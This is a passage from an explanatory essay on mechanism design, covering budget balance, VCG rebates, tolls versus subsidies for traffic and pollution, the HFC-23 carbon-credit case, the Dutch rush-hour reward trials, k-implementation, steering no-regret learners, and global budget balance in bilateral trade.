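| Method | Average total gain if values are 10, 8 and 5 | If values are 10, 8 and 0 | If values are 10, 0 and 0 |
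|---|---|---|---|
| VCG, surplus lost | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Drawing lots | 7.67 | 6 | 3.33 |
| VCG with Cavallo's rebates | 8 | 4.67 | 10 |
| Excluding one person at random | 9.33 | 9.33 | 6.67 |

Exclusion works badly when one person values the item far more than anyone else, but with n people it still keeps at least (n − 1)/n of the highest value on average. This guarantee is better than that of the worst-case optimal rebates for up to five people and worse for six or more. Faltings found that his scheme left agents significantly better off than VCG on randomly generated problems, but VCG without rebates is easy to beat, as the housemates' lottery shows.

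Destroying an item can leave the group better off. When three people valued two items at 10 each, VCG left them with no net gain. If they destroy one item and auction the other, the winner pays 10 and Cavallo's rule returns all of it, so the group gains 10. Guo lists destroying items among several ways to raise total welfare through an inefficient allocation. If only two people wanted the items, destroying one would be a bad mistake, because each could have had one for free.

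A better method for this case, which Moulin credits to Jason Hartline, gives one item to an arbitrary member, who also receives the money from auctioning the rest to the others. If all three people value an item at 10, the group gains the full 20. With p items, this method loses at most 1/p of the possible value, and the transfers always sum to zero.

### Letting a computer choose the rebates

A designer who knows how likely different values are can try to maximise the average rebate instead of the worst-case rebate. According to Guo, the best simple formula of this kind is almost optimal for large groups. More complicated problems may have no convenient formula, and Kinoshita and colleagues cite several papers that use approximate methods instead.

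One approach is to train a neural network to calculate each agent's rebate from the other agents' reports. Because an agent's own report does not affect its rebate, honesty remains a dominant strategy however badly the network performs.

Training cannot guarantee weak balance as easily. A network trained on groups of three whose lowest bid is always well below the second-highest might learn to pay each person 40% of the second-highest bid among the others. For the housemates, this returns 7.2 of the 8, which is more than Cavallo's rule returns. But if Finn also valued the car at 8, the rebates would come to 9.6 and the scheme would lose 1.6. The designer therefore needs either a proof that the scheme never loses money, whatever people report, or enough reserves to cover a loss.

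### Tolls that drivers never get back

The same question arises when the designer can see what people do. *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) counts a toll as a loss to drivers, just like a delay. This makes sense if refunds are impractical or if the "toll" is itself a delay. By this measure, the toll in the two-road example at the start helps drivers only if the designer refunds it.

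Cole and colleagues prove that if every road's delay rises linearly with traffic, charging each driver for the delay they cause others never reduces drivers' total costs unless they get some of the money back. If delay rises with traffic in some other ways, the charges can reduce total costs even without refunds.

A different toll may still help without refunds. Suppose one unit of drivers can go from home to work through either a northern or a southern junction. Each route has one wide road with a delay of 1 and one narrow road whose delay equals the share of drivers on it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. A shortcut with no delay runs from the northern junction to the southern one, so a driver can take both narrow roads. Everyone does this and has a delay of 2.

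| Policy | Delay for each driver | Toll paid by each driver | Total cost to each driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tolls | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Toll of 1/2 on each narrow road, money kept | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Toll of 1/2 on each narrow road, equal refunds | 3/2 | 0 after refund | 3/2 |
| Toll of 1/2 on the shortcut | 3/2 | 0 | 3/2 |

The toll keeps drivers off the shortcut by cancelling the time they could save there. Half the drivers take each of the other two routes and nobody pays the toll, so it is strongly balanced on path without any refunds. The city could achieve the same result by closing the shortcut. Cole and colleagues show that when delays rise linearly with traffic, no unrefunded toll does better than closing the right roads, and neither can cut drivers' costs by more than a quarter. When delays rise in other ways, tolls can be much better than closures.

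Equal refunds are much easier to find than tolls that nobody pays. Assuming a standard conjecture in computer science, Cole and colleagues prove that when delays rise in a straight line with traffic, no fast method can always find unrefunded tolls that keep drivers' costs less than a third above the minimum. Charging no tolls already keeps those costs at most a third above the minimum.

### When the designer wants a surplus

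A designer who keeps the surplus has a reason to make it larger. For the four farms that share a reservoir, the right tax was 3 per unit pumped. At a tax of r, each farm pumps 9 − r units, so the designer collects

4r(9 − r)

The scheme collects 72 at the right rate, but it collects the most, 81, at a rate of 4.5. Each farm then pumps 4.5 units instead of 6, so the group leaves water unused that it should have pumped. Even at the right rate, if the designer keeps the money, each farm ends up with 0 instead of the 13.5 it had with no scheme.

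Sometimes the designer can profit by providing a worse service. The slides *Budget Balance in Social Choice* (Faltings, 2006) give an example in which an airport auctions two take-off slots to four airlines, which value a slot at 10, 8, 3 and 1. Each winner pays 3, so the airport collects 6. If the airport closes a runway, claiming it needs maintenance, and offers only one slot, the price rises to 8. The airport then collects 2 more, while the total value of the flights falls from 18 to 10.

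Cavallo's rebates happen to remove this temptation. They return 3 of the 6 with two slots and 5.5 of the 8 with one, so an airport that keeps the rest gets 3 with both slots open and 2.5 with one closed. The airport could still gain in other ways, such as by entering a fake bid just below the highest one in a single-slot auction without rebates.

Faltings proposes giving the airport none of the auction revenue and letting it earn ordinary fees for its services, so that it makes more money by handling more flights. The auction money goes to a randomly excluded airline, which leaves the airlines with an average total of 15, compared with 12 if the airport keeps the revenue.

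An excluded airline may not want the money if it needs the slot for connecting flights. Faltings therefore suggests excluding different airlines from different parts of the problem. An airline could then receive the payments for slots at airports where its requests have no influence, and still compete for slots elsewhere.

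## Do a toll and a subsidy of the same size work equally well?

In the two-road example at the start, a toll of 1/2 on the first road produces the same traffic as a subsidy of 1/2 on the second. This assumes that the number of drivers is fixed, that they all respond to money in the same way, and that they can't increase the payments they receive by changing what they do beforehand.

*Give or Take?* (Rouwendal, Verhoef and Knockaert, 2010) explains that, under the same conditions, the equivalence also holds for rush-hour traffic. In its model, drivers queue at a bottleneck because they all want to arrive at the same time. A toll that peaks at the most popular time can replace the queue and halve the total cost, because queuing wastes time while the toll only transfers money. A reward that grows the further a driver arrives from that time works just as well.

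### Payments capped at a share of the delay

The price of anarchy is the ratio of equilibrium delay to the lowest possible delay, and it was 4/3 on the two roads. For a class of networks, it is the largest such ratio in the class. A designer who must choose a rule before knowing the network can use this worst-case ratio to compare rules.

Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2019), in *Carrots or Sticks?*, cap the toll or subsidy on each road at a share β of that road's delay. They prove that, under this cap, the best subsidy does at least as well as the best toll if all drivers respond to money in the same way.

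The proof relies on the fact that drivers only compare routes. If a road has delay ℓ and toll τ, multiplying ℓ + τ by the same positive number λ on every road leaves the cheapest route unchanged. The designer can do this by replacing the toll with

λτ + (λ − 1)ℓ

A toll within the cap makes the road cost between ℓ and (1 + β)ℓ. If β is below 1, the designer can set λ at 1 − β, and the cost then lies between (1 − β)ℓ and (1 − β²)ℓ. This is a subsidy within the same cap, so every permitted toll has a permitted subsidy that produces the same traffic. (For larger caps, dividing by 1 + β works.)

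A toll cannot always match the effect of a subsidy with the same cap. If both are capped at 1/4 of a road's cost, a toll can raise that road's cost relative to another's by a factor of at most 1.25, while a subsidy can change the relative cost by a factor of up to 1/0.75, or about 1.33.

When delays rise in a straight line with traffic, *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* gives the price of anarchy under the best rule that sets each road's payment from its own delay formula:

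4/(3 + 2k − k²)

Here k is β for tolls and β/(1 − β) for subsidies, until k reaches 1 and the ratio stays at 1.

| Cap, as a share of delay | Best toll | Best subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 1/4 | 1.164 | 1.125 |
| 1/2 | 1.067 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

We can see where these numbers come from by changing the second road's delay in the two-road example. With a cap of 1/4, the toll performs worst when that delay is 1.25. Everyone can then take the first road, at a delay of 1 plus a toll of 1/4, so total delay is 1 instead of the best possible 0.859. The subsidy performs worst when the second road's delay is 4/3. It reduces that road's cost from 4/3 to 1, but everyone may still take the first road, so total delay is again 1, compared with a best possible 0.889.

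The subsidy does better in these examples partly because it is larger, at 1/3 compared with 1/4 for the toll. Both are capped at the same percentage of the delay, and the subsidy applies to a longer delay. If the cap were a fixed sum, the two would work equally well on two roads, because only the difference between the roads' charges affects behaviour. Even with a cap, the subsidy needs outside funding.

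### Drivers who respond differently to money

The ranking can reverse when a euro matters more to some drivers than to others. Suppose a driver judges a road by its delay plus s times the payment, where s is the driver's sensitivity to money. *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls* gives an example with five roads and two equal groups of drivers, one with s = 2 and the other with s = 1/2. With no incentive, the ratio of actual total delay to the lowest possible total delay is 1.465. A toll reduces it to 1.04, but a subsidy only to 1.32. If every driver had s = 1, either would reduce it to 1.

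A simpler case shows how such a gap can arise. On the original two roads, the designer could charge drivers on the first road a toll equal to its traffic, or pay drivers on the second road half of the second road's delay. Both produce the best split if s, the sensitivity that all drivers share, is 1, but suppose the designer has misjudged s.

| True sensitivity | Share on first road, toll | Delay ratio, toll | Share on first road, subsidy | Delay ratio, subsidy |
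|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1.04 | 3/4 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1.04 | 0 | 1.33 |

The toll does better because it falls as drivers leave the first road. A fixed toll of 1/2 would do as badly as the fixed subsidy. On two known roads, the designer could match the varying toll by paying each second-road driver an amount equal to the traffic on the first road. Subsidies are therefore most clearly worse when the designer needs one rule for many networks.

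Very large tolls can remove almost all of the loss. The designer charges drivers on each road k times the delay that one more driver there adds to the total. If k is large, the toll outweighs the driver's own delay, so drivers of every sensitivity choose the route with the lowest toll, which is where they add least to total delay. On the two roads, with k = 10, total delay is within 0.3% of the minimum whether s is 1/2 or 2. But every driver pays at least 10 for a trip with a delay of at most 1, so people would stop travelling unless the designer returned most of the money.

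Large subsidies cannot do the same if the designer sets each road's subsidy from its delay formula alone. Under such a rule, a driver receives twice as much for two identical stretches in a row as for one, so once the subsidy outweighs the delay, drivers prefer the longer route. Tolls that double with the length of the route push drivers towards the shorter one.

With a cap, the better choice depends on how much drivers differ. For parallel roads with linear delays and a cap of 40%, the paper's formulas favour the subsidy until the most sensitive driver is 6.25 times as sensitive as the least. Beyond that, the toll has the better guarantee. (This assumes that the designer knows the range and that the highest and lowest sensitivities multiply to 1.)

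### A subsidy attracts newcomers

Tolls and subsidies also differ when people can choose whether to take part. On the two roads, each driver bears a cost of 1 under the toll and 1/2 under the subsidy. In either case, an extra driver would take the second road and add 1 to total delay. The toll keeps away everyone who values the trip at less than 1, which is right because their trips would add more delay than they are worth. The subsidy attracts even someone who values the trip at only 0.6. The balanced toll and subsidy has the same fault to a lesser degree, because it attracts people who value the trip at between 3/4 and 1.

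Rouwendal and colleagues find that this effect can cancel the benefit of a reward. The more strongly the number of drivers responds to the cost of a trip, the fewer drivers the designer should reward. In their simulation with the most responsive drivers, whose numbers rise by about 0.8% when the cost falls by 1%, rewarding more than 90% of them is worse than doing nothing. When payments change only in steps during the rush hour, a balanced mix of tolls and rewards does better than a reward alone but worse than a toll.

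William Baumol and Wallace Oates, and later Mitchell Polinsky, studied the same problem for pollution. Suppose a firm earns π(e) from emitting e tons. The designer can tax each ton at τ, or pay τ for each ton below a baseline E. Under the subsidy, the firm's profit is

π(e) + τ(E − e) = [π(e) − τe] + τE

The part in square brackets is the firm's profit under the tax. One more ton costs the firm τ under either scheme, so a firm that stays in business chooses the same emissions. But the subsidy also gives it τE for being in business.

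For example, a brick kiln that emits e tons earns 10e − e²/2 before the fixed cost of staying open, and each ton causes harm of 4. Without a scheme, it emits 10 tons and earns 50 before fixed costs. A tax of 4 per ton cuts emissions to 6 tons and these earnings to 18. A subsidy of 4 for each ton below 10 also cuts emissions to 6 tons but raises earnings to 58.

Suppose six people could each run a kiln, with fixed costs of 10, 30, 45, 55, 55 and 55. The price of bricks does not change. In the balanced scheme, as with the four farms, each open kiln pays the tax and receives the average of what the others pay.

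| Scheme | Kilns open | Total emissions | Designer's net receipt | Total gain, after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 30 | 0 | −55 |
| Tax | 1 | 6 | 24 | 8 |
| Balanced tax and rebate | 2 | 12 | 0 | −4 |
| Subsidy | 6 | 36 | −96 | −142 |

The subsidy makes each open kiln 40% cleaner but raises total emissions by 20%. The balanced scheme avoids most of this increase because the kilns as a group receive no outside money. It still keeps open one kiln that should close, because the rebate goes only to kilns that operate.

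The designer can correct this by paying only the original three kilns, whether or not they stay open. A kiln that closes then receives 40 for cutting its emissions to zero. The two with fixed costs of 30 and 45 would close, and total emissions would fall to 6 tons, as under the tax. The designer would still pay out 96 and would have to tax any new kilns.

### Paying for reductions rewards a high starting point

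If a baseline depends on past behaviour, a firm can manipulate it, as with the farms' allowances. Under the formula, the firm's reward is τ for each extra ton in E.

If the baseline is the kiln's emissions in the year before the subsidy starts, and the subsidy lasts one year, the kiln emits 14 tons in the baseline year instead of 10. This lowers that year's profit by 8 but raises the later payment by 16. In the second year it emits 6 tons. The two-year total is 20 tons, the same as with no scheme, so the designer has paid 32 without reducing emissions. A longer scheme does no better, because if the payments last T years, the kiln emits 10 + 4T tons in the baseline year, and the extra 4T tons cancel its later reductions.

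A well-known case involved HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme, let factories in developing countries destroy the gas and sell credits to emitters in richer countries. One ton of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide. *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010), a briefing by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, reported that destroying the gas was cheap and that the credits could bring in five times as much profit as the refrigerant. DNA's *Are toxic gases being created just to earn carbon credits?* (2012) reported that HFC-23 accounted for more than half of all credits issued up to July 2012.

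A factory could limit its HFC-23 to 1.5% of its HCFC-22 output or less, but Inside Climate News' *China, India Opposed To Closing $5 Billion Loophole in Kyoto Treaty* (2010) reported that the ratio could double when credits were available. If a factory making 10,000 tons of HCFC-22 went from 1.5% to 3%, it would produce another 150 tons of HFC-23, which could earn about 1.76 million credits. If it destroyed all the extra gas, its HFC-23 emissions would not rise, but the buyers of those credits could emit another 1.76 million tons of carbon dioxide.

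Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. Total HCFC-22 production also seemed to depend mainly on the scheme's rules. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2010), another campaign group, reported that two factories raised their waste rates once they could earn credits, and that several others produced exactly the amount of refrigerant eligible each year. The World Bank, which had invested in the credits, defended the method.

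These patterns are strong evidence that some of the reductions were not real, though they don't show that the whole scheme increased emissions. Munnings, Leard and Bento point out that the scheme's net effect also depends on conservative rules that gave some projects fewer credits than they had earned.

The countries in the treaty also recognised that credits for new factories could raise world production of HCFC-22, HFC-23 or both, according to a document from the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate body. The campaign group NRDC says in *The Curious Case of HFC-23* that the credits led to excess production of HCFC-22, which lowered its price and discouraged its users from switching to alternatives.

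Schneider proposed basing the credits on a stricter benchmark for HFC-23. A benchmark that the factory cannot influence removes the reward for creating extra waste per ton of refrigerant, but if that benchmark is still generous, the factory is still rewarded for making more refrigerant.

### Paying drivers to avoid the rush hour

In the Netherlands, several projects known as Spitsmijden ("avoiding the peak") paid volunteers to keep their cars off busy roads. The first trial lasted ten weeks in 2006 and had 340 participants. *Introducing Spitsmijden* reports that a reward of €3 a day cut participants' peak trips by 46%, and €7 cut them by 61%. If every avoided trip earned the reward, then for every 100 peak trips participants had made before the trial, the €3 reward cost €138 and the €7 reward cost €427. Raising the reward from €3 to €7 therefore cost about €19 for each additional trip avoided.

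Later projects were larger. A Dutch government evaluation, *Resultaten mobiliteitsprojecten* (2011), counted almost 30,000 participants, who made 35% to 50% fewer peak trips on average. A typical project prevented 600 to 800 trips a day and reduced local peak traffic by 4% to 8%. Rewards averaged about €4 per avoided trip, or roughly €2,400 to €3,200 a day for a typical project. The evaluation estimated that a reduction of a few per cent could cut congestion by 10% to 20% on very congested roads. It concluded that the benefits exceeded the costs if a project ran for at least six months to a year, long enough to recover the set-up costs.

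It is harder to know how many of these trips the rewards prevented. One project paid drivers €4 for each trip across the Waal bridge into Nijmegen that they cut, compared with a reference period. Participants' peak trips fell from 12,858 to 7,148 a week, a drop that would cost nearly €23,000 a week in rewards. But roadworks during the project also gave drivers a reason to stay away, and some would have changed jobs or routes anyway.

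The 2006 trial gives better evidence that the rewards changed behaviour, because most participants returned to their old habits when the rewards ended (Tertoolen and Ruijs, 2015, *Factsheet Spitsmijden*). A randomised trial tests cause and effect more directly by comparing people who receive the incentive with similar people who do not. *Transport Pricing to Promote E-biking and Reduce Externalities* (Roth, Schwab and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial with 1,085 people in Switzerland. Payments based on the harms and benefits of each participant's travel reduced the costs that participants imposed on others by 6.9%.

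The Dutch organisers of the 2006 trial used number-plate cameras to identify frequent drivers before inviting them, which made it harder to inflate the baseline. This would work less well if people came to expect such projects. Participants could also cheat by driving another car. The 2011 evaluation found that nearly all participants acted in good faith. But in a 2016 parliamentary debate (Tweede Kamer, *Maatregelen verkeersveiligheid*), one member put the total fraud at up to €7 million. Another read out an online story, which he could not confirm, about a former trainee who received €48 a month for 18 months, or €864 in total, for avoiding roads he no longer needed to use.

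Drivers who already avoided the rush hour received nothing, and Tertoolen and Ruijs question whether this is fair. If the rewards make the road faster, other drivers may also take the empty space. *Introducing Spitsmijden* calls this the most important drawback and recommends rewards for temporary problems rather than permanent congestion.

### When a subsidy is still the better choice

For a road authority that cannot introduce a toll, the useful comparison is between a reward and no scheme at all. Dutch politicians had been debating road pricing since 1988, but the reward projects could start with volunteers. Participants do not have to pay, so these projects arouse less opposition than a toll, though taxpayers fund them.

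A reward also suits temporary disruption, such as roadworks or a large sporting event. Few people will move house or change jobs because a road is clearer for three months, so newcomers are less likely to cancel out the benefit. Rouwendal and colleagues recommend rewards in these cases, and suggest combining them with tolls if the number of drivers is likely to change a lot in response.

Some rewards may have a lasting effect. In a later trial in the province of Brabant, about 2,300 participants started each month with up to €100 and lost a little whenever they drove at peak times. They avoided 53% of their peak trips during the trial, according to Verkeerskunde, a Dutch traffic journal. Four months after the payments stopped, they were still avoiding 47%, Tertoolen and Ruijs report. If that habit persisted, a year of payments could be cheaper than it first appears. But *MKBA methoden en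 bereikbaarheid* (2018), from the CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, still listed how long such effects last among the gaps in knowledge.

When an activity benefits other people, a subsidy's tendency to attract newcomers is an advantage. If each beehive adds 4 to the value of nearby orchards' harvest, a payment of 4 per hive encourages beekeepers to keep more hives and attracts new beekeepers whose bees bring more benefit than they cost to keep. Charging 4 for each hive below some target would give existing beekeepers the same reason to add a hive, but it would drive some of them out of business.

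## Must the books balance in every outcome and every round?

The rewards for avoiding the Dutch rush hour cost money because drivers collected them. But a promised reward can change behaviour even if nobody collects it, just as a fine can work even if nobody pays it. A designer can therefore allow a deficit in outcomes that should never happen and still break even in the one that does. If the scheme runs many times, it can also lose money in some rounds and make it up in others.

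### Promises that nobody collects

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies an outsider who can influence a game only by promising the agents payments of zero or more that depend on what they do. The outsider cannot change the rules, forbid any action or take money from anyone.

In their example, two agents each choose between a fast machine and a slow one. An agent gets 6 from having the fast machine to itself and 4 from having the slow one to itself. If both choose the same machine, each gets half what it would get alone. There are two equilibria in which the agents use different machines, but the agents have no way to know which one to expect, so they may well choose the same machine.

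Suppose the outsider wants agent 1 on the fast machine and agent 2 on the slow one. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose slow. The table gives agent 1's payoff first.

| | Agent 2 chooses fast | Agent 2 chooses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses fast | 3 + 10, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 chooses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 + 10 |

Agent 1 now does better on the fast machine and agent 2 on the slow one, whatever the other does. They choose different machines, and the outsider pays nothing.

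One action dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that agents avoid dominated actions, which is weaker than assuming they find a particular equilibrium. A set of promises is a k-implementation if it leads such agents to a desired outcome and the outsider never has to pay them more than k in total, and in this example k is zero.

### Which outcomes cost nothing

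The outsider pays only the promises attached to the outcome that actually happens. Let z be the desired outcome. If everyone else does their part in z, agent i must receive at least as much as it could gain by departing alone. The lowest possible cost is therefore

k(z) = Σ_i max_{x_i} [u_i(x_i, z_{−i}) − u_i(z_i, z_{−i})]

where u_i is agent i's payoff in the original game, x_i is any action it could take and z_{−i} is what the others do in z. Promises attached to other outcomes can be as large as necessary, because they cost nothing if the agents behave as predicted.

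The cost is zero exactly when no agent can gain by departing alone, which means the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Putting both agents on the slow machine would cost 8, because each could gain 4 by switching. Stopping the upstream farm from polluting the lake costs 30, the same as the smallest deficit that a voluntary scheme for the farms could run. In the prisoner's dilemma where players supported cooperation with payments of 0.4 to each other, an outsider would have to pay 0.8. Unpaid promises can only help agents settle on a good equilibrium that already exists.

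The outsider may be happy with any of several outcomes. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, describe which sets of actions can be brought about for free, extending the result about single equilibria. They also prove that finding the cheapest promises for a set of outcomes is NP-hard, even with two players and a budget of zero, so no fast method is likely to solve every case. The hard part is choosing which desired action should dominate each unwanted one. Monderer and Tennenholtz had claimed a hardness result earlier, but other researchers found an error in the proof.

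A designer can save money by moving a promised payment to a different outcome. In a small example, the first player gets 1 from a safe action and either 2 or 0 from a risky one, depending on whether the second player chooses left or right. The second player always gets 1. To get the outcome "safe, left", the designer must pay the first player 1 for choosing safe when the second chooses left. The designer could also pay the second player 0.1 in that outcome, for a total of 1.1. If the designer instead promises the 0.1 for choosing left when the first player takes the risky action, left still dominates right, but the total falls to 1.

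### Credit, reserves and mistakes

The agents must believe that the outsider would pay, and the outsider must be able to see what they did. In the machine example, the outsider needs 10 in reserve, even though the scheme should cost nothing. If each agent independently makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, they collide 9.5% of the time and the outsider pays an average of 0.95 per game.

Promises of 10 are much larger than necessary. If both choose fast, agent 1 needs 1 more to do as well as it would on the slow machine, and if both choose slow, agent 2 needs 4 more. Promises of 1 and 4 still make the desired actions dominant, and with the same mistakes they cost only about 0.24 per game.

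Large promises also make collusion profitable. With promises of 10, the agents can both choose fast and receive 16 between them instead of 10. If agent 1 then passes 5 to agent 2, each ends up with 8, more than if they had behaved as the outsider wanted. With promises of 1 and 4, colliding never brings the agents more than 8 in total, so they have no reason to do it.

A designer with the power to fine people could eliminate the risk of a deficit by fining agent 1 one unit of money for taking agent 2's machine, and agent 2 four units for taking agent 1's. The desired actions are again dominant, but the designer pays nothing in any outcome, as with the group penalties for teams.

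Private information is another obstacle. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that an outsider who lacks the agents' private information cannot always produce even an equilibrium for free, though it can produce certain equilibria of VCG auctions for free.

### Steering agents who learn from experience

Agents who learn by trial and error may take a long time to give up a dominated action, or never give it up. Suppose two firms choose every week between an old file format and a new one. Each gets 1 if both choose new, 1/2 if both choose old and nothing if they choose differently. Promising 1/2 to a firm that chooses new when the other chooses old makes new the dominant action, and costs nothing if both choose new.

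But if both firms have always chosen old, experience gives them no reason to change, because each gets 1/2 now and would have got the same 1/2 from the promise if it had chosen new.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies how a designer can move such agents. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned in total by always taking its best single action, given what the others did. A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret per round tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. Many standard learning methods have this property, typically with total regret that grows like √T over T rounds.

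The designer can add a small bonus α for any firm that chooses new, whatever the other firm does. New is then better than old by at least α in every round. If a firm's average regret is r, it can choose old in at most a share r/α of the rounds. The designer pays each firm at most α per round in bonuses, plus 1/2 whenever that firm chooses new and the other chooses old. The average payment per firm is therefore at most

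α + r/(2α)

A larger bonus leads to fewer wrong choices but costs more when the firms choose correctly. With a bonus of √r, both the bonus and the share of wrong choices are small. The table uses this bonus and assumes each firm's total regret is √T.

| Rounds | Bonus | Wrong choices, at most | Average payment per firm, at most | Total payment per firm, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.15 | 1,500 |
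| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 3.2% | 0.047 | 47,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.015 | 1,500,000 |

Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for any one-stage game with payoffs between 0 and 1, as long as the target is an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Their designer promises 1 instead of 1/2 to an agent who follows the plan when somebody else does not. The average payment over T rounds falls like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

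The total payment still grows without limit, so the scheme does not satisfy weak balance over any number of rounds. It can still be worth the cost. Over 10,000 rounds, both firms choose new at least 80% of the time, which raises their total payoff before payments from 10,000 to at least 16,000, while the designer pays them at most 3,000.

A fixed total budget cannot work, however large. Suppose the designer can spend only 100 and both firms choose old. To give either firm a reason to switch alone, the designer must offer it more than 1/2. The firm can switch for one round, collect the money and go back to old. The budget runs out after fewer than 200 such rounds, and from then on the firms can choose old without regret. Zhang and colleagues show that no-regret learners can behave like this whatever payment rule the designer uses.

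### What the designer has to see

In a game where everyone acts once per round, the designer needs to observe only those actions. The designer must also know the game's payoffs and an upper limit on the agents' regret, because the right bonus depends on that limit.

Games with several stages can be harder to influence, because the designer may never find out what agents would have done in situations that did not arise. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, n hunters can each choose to hunt a hare or a stag. With probability n/(n + 1), one randomly chosen hunter goes out alone and gets 1/2 for choosing hare and nothing for choosing stag. Otherwise the hunters choose one after another, starting with a random one, and each gets 1 if they all choose stag. If any of them chooses hare, the hunt ends immediately and they all get nothing. A hunter cannot tell which kind of hunt it is.

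Everyone does best if they all choose stag, but all choosing hare is also an equilibrium. To persuade one hunter to switch, the designer could pay for choosing stag alone, but it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched. The only other useful promise is to pay a hunter who goes first in a joint hunt and chooses stag if the next hunter then chooses hare. When all the others choose hare, this happens so rarely that the promised payment must be at least n/2, where n is the number of hunters. With a hundred hunters that is 50, although nobody can win more than 1 in the game itself.

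A designer that sees only the agents' moves therefore cannot rely on any fixed cap on its payments per round. If the cap can rise with the number of rounds, steering is possible, but the average payment falls only like T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. If the designer can see the agents' complete plans, perhaps because the agents are programs it can inspect, a fixed cap is enough and the average payment again falls at the faster rate of T^(−1/4).

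Payments alone also cannot lead agents to every equilibrium in which they randomise. Zhang and colleagues solve this by having the designer privately recommend an action to each agent and reward agents who follow the recommendation. If the designer can also see the agents' complete plans, it can work out the best target while steering them, with average payments that fall like T^(−1/6).

### Saving first and spending later

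A designer who can collect money as well as pay it can avoid losing money overall, rather than just keep its average loss small. *No-Regret Learning in Bilateral Trade via Global Budget Balance* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) studies a broker who tries to arrange a sale between a new seller and a new buyer in each round. The broker offers the seller a price p and the buyer a price q. If both accept, the broker makes a profit of q − p, which may be negative. Weak balance in every round requires q to be at least p. Global budget balance requires only that the total profit over all rounds be at least zero.

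The broker starts with no money and may not offer prices that could take its reserve below zero. Bernasconi and colleagues show that this rule is necessary even if the broker only has to be certain of balancing its books at the end. If the reserve ever became negative, every later buyer might value the item at nothing, and the broker could never recover its loss. The broker therefore never needs credit, whereas the road operator needed it for busy days because its tolls and subsidies balanced only on average.

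Deficits are useful because the broker doesn't know the traders' values. Suppose the seller's value is 0 and the buyer's is 0.501 in half of the rounds, and the values are 0.5 and 1 in the rest. A single price between 0.5 and 0.501 would produce every trade, and any other single price would lose half of them. The right range could be anywhere between 0 and 1 and much narrower than 0.001, so a broker who must balance every round may never find it.

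A broker who pays sellers 0.51 and charges buyers 0.50 loses 0.01 on each trade, but everyone accepts, so the broker doesn't need to find the exact price. With steps of 0.01, just 100 such pairs cover every possible price.

Over 10,000 rounds, such prices lose at most 100, so the broker first builds up a reserve of 100. If it pays sellers 0.5 and charges buyers 1, it makes 0.5 on each trade of the second kind and reaches 100 after about 400 rounds. Meanwhile, the traders miss about 200 trades of the first kind, worth about 100 in total. For the remaining 9,600 rounds, the broker pays sellers 0.51 and charges buyers 0.50, loses 96 and finishes with 4. The traders and the broker together get about 98% of what the perfect price would have produced, compared with about 50% if the broker balances every round and misses the right range.

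This calculation assumes that the broker knows which pairs of prices to offer. In Bernasconi and colleagues' method, the broker has to learn them in both phases. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that, apart from a small error, the most profitable pair always earns at least 1/(12 log T) of the gains that the best single price would produce. So if the reserve grows slowly, there was little to gain from trade in those rounds, and the broker lost little by saving up.

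The buyers who pay the high early prices do not benefit from the later deficits. A global balance would be easier to defend if the same group traded regularly than if strangers each traded once.

### How much faster the broker can learn

The broker's regret is the gap between the total gains from trade it produces and the gains the best single price would have produced. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average shortfall per round tends to zero. If it grows in proportion to T, the broker may keep falling short by a fixed amount per round.

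The table shows how the lowest regret that the broker can guarantee grows, leaving out logarithmic factors. The rates are as given in Jin (2026), *Tight Regret Bounds for Bilateral Trade under Semi Feedback*. "Steady" values come from the same unknown probabilities in every round, while "arbitrary" values can follow any pattern.

| What the broker learns after each round | Traders' values | Balance in every round | Balance in total |
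|---|---|---|---|
| Both values | Steady | T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) |
| Both values | Arbitrary | T | T^(1/2) |
| One trader's value, and whether they traded | Steady | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| One trader's value, and whether they traded | Arbitrary | T | T^(2/3) |
| Only who accepted, or whether they traded | Steady, buyer and seller independent | T | T^(2/3) |
| Only who accepted, or whether they traded | Steady but related, or arbitrary | T | T^(3/4) |

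If values are steady and the broker finds out at least one trader's value, balancing every round does not slow its learning much. If it learns only whether people accept its prices, which is often the realistic case, it cannot balance every round and also guarantee that its average loss will disappear. Bernasconi and colleagues cite an earlier result that, when values are arbitrary, such a broker can guarantee about half the gains of the best single price, but no more.

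For a million rounds, T^(1/2) is 1,000, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(3/4) is about 31,600. The actual guarantees are much weaker because they include large constants. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that regret with full information is at most 92(log T)^(3/2)√T. For a million rounds, this bound is more than a million, the most the broker could lose. It becomes useful only after tens of millions of rounds, although the method may do much better in practice.

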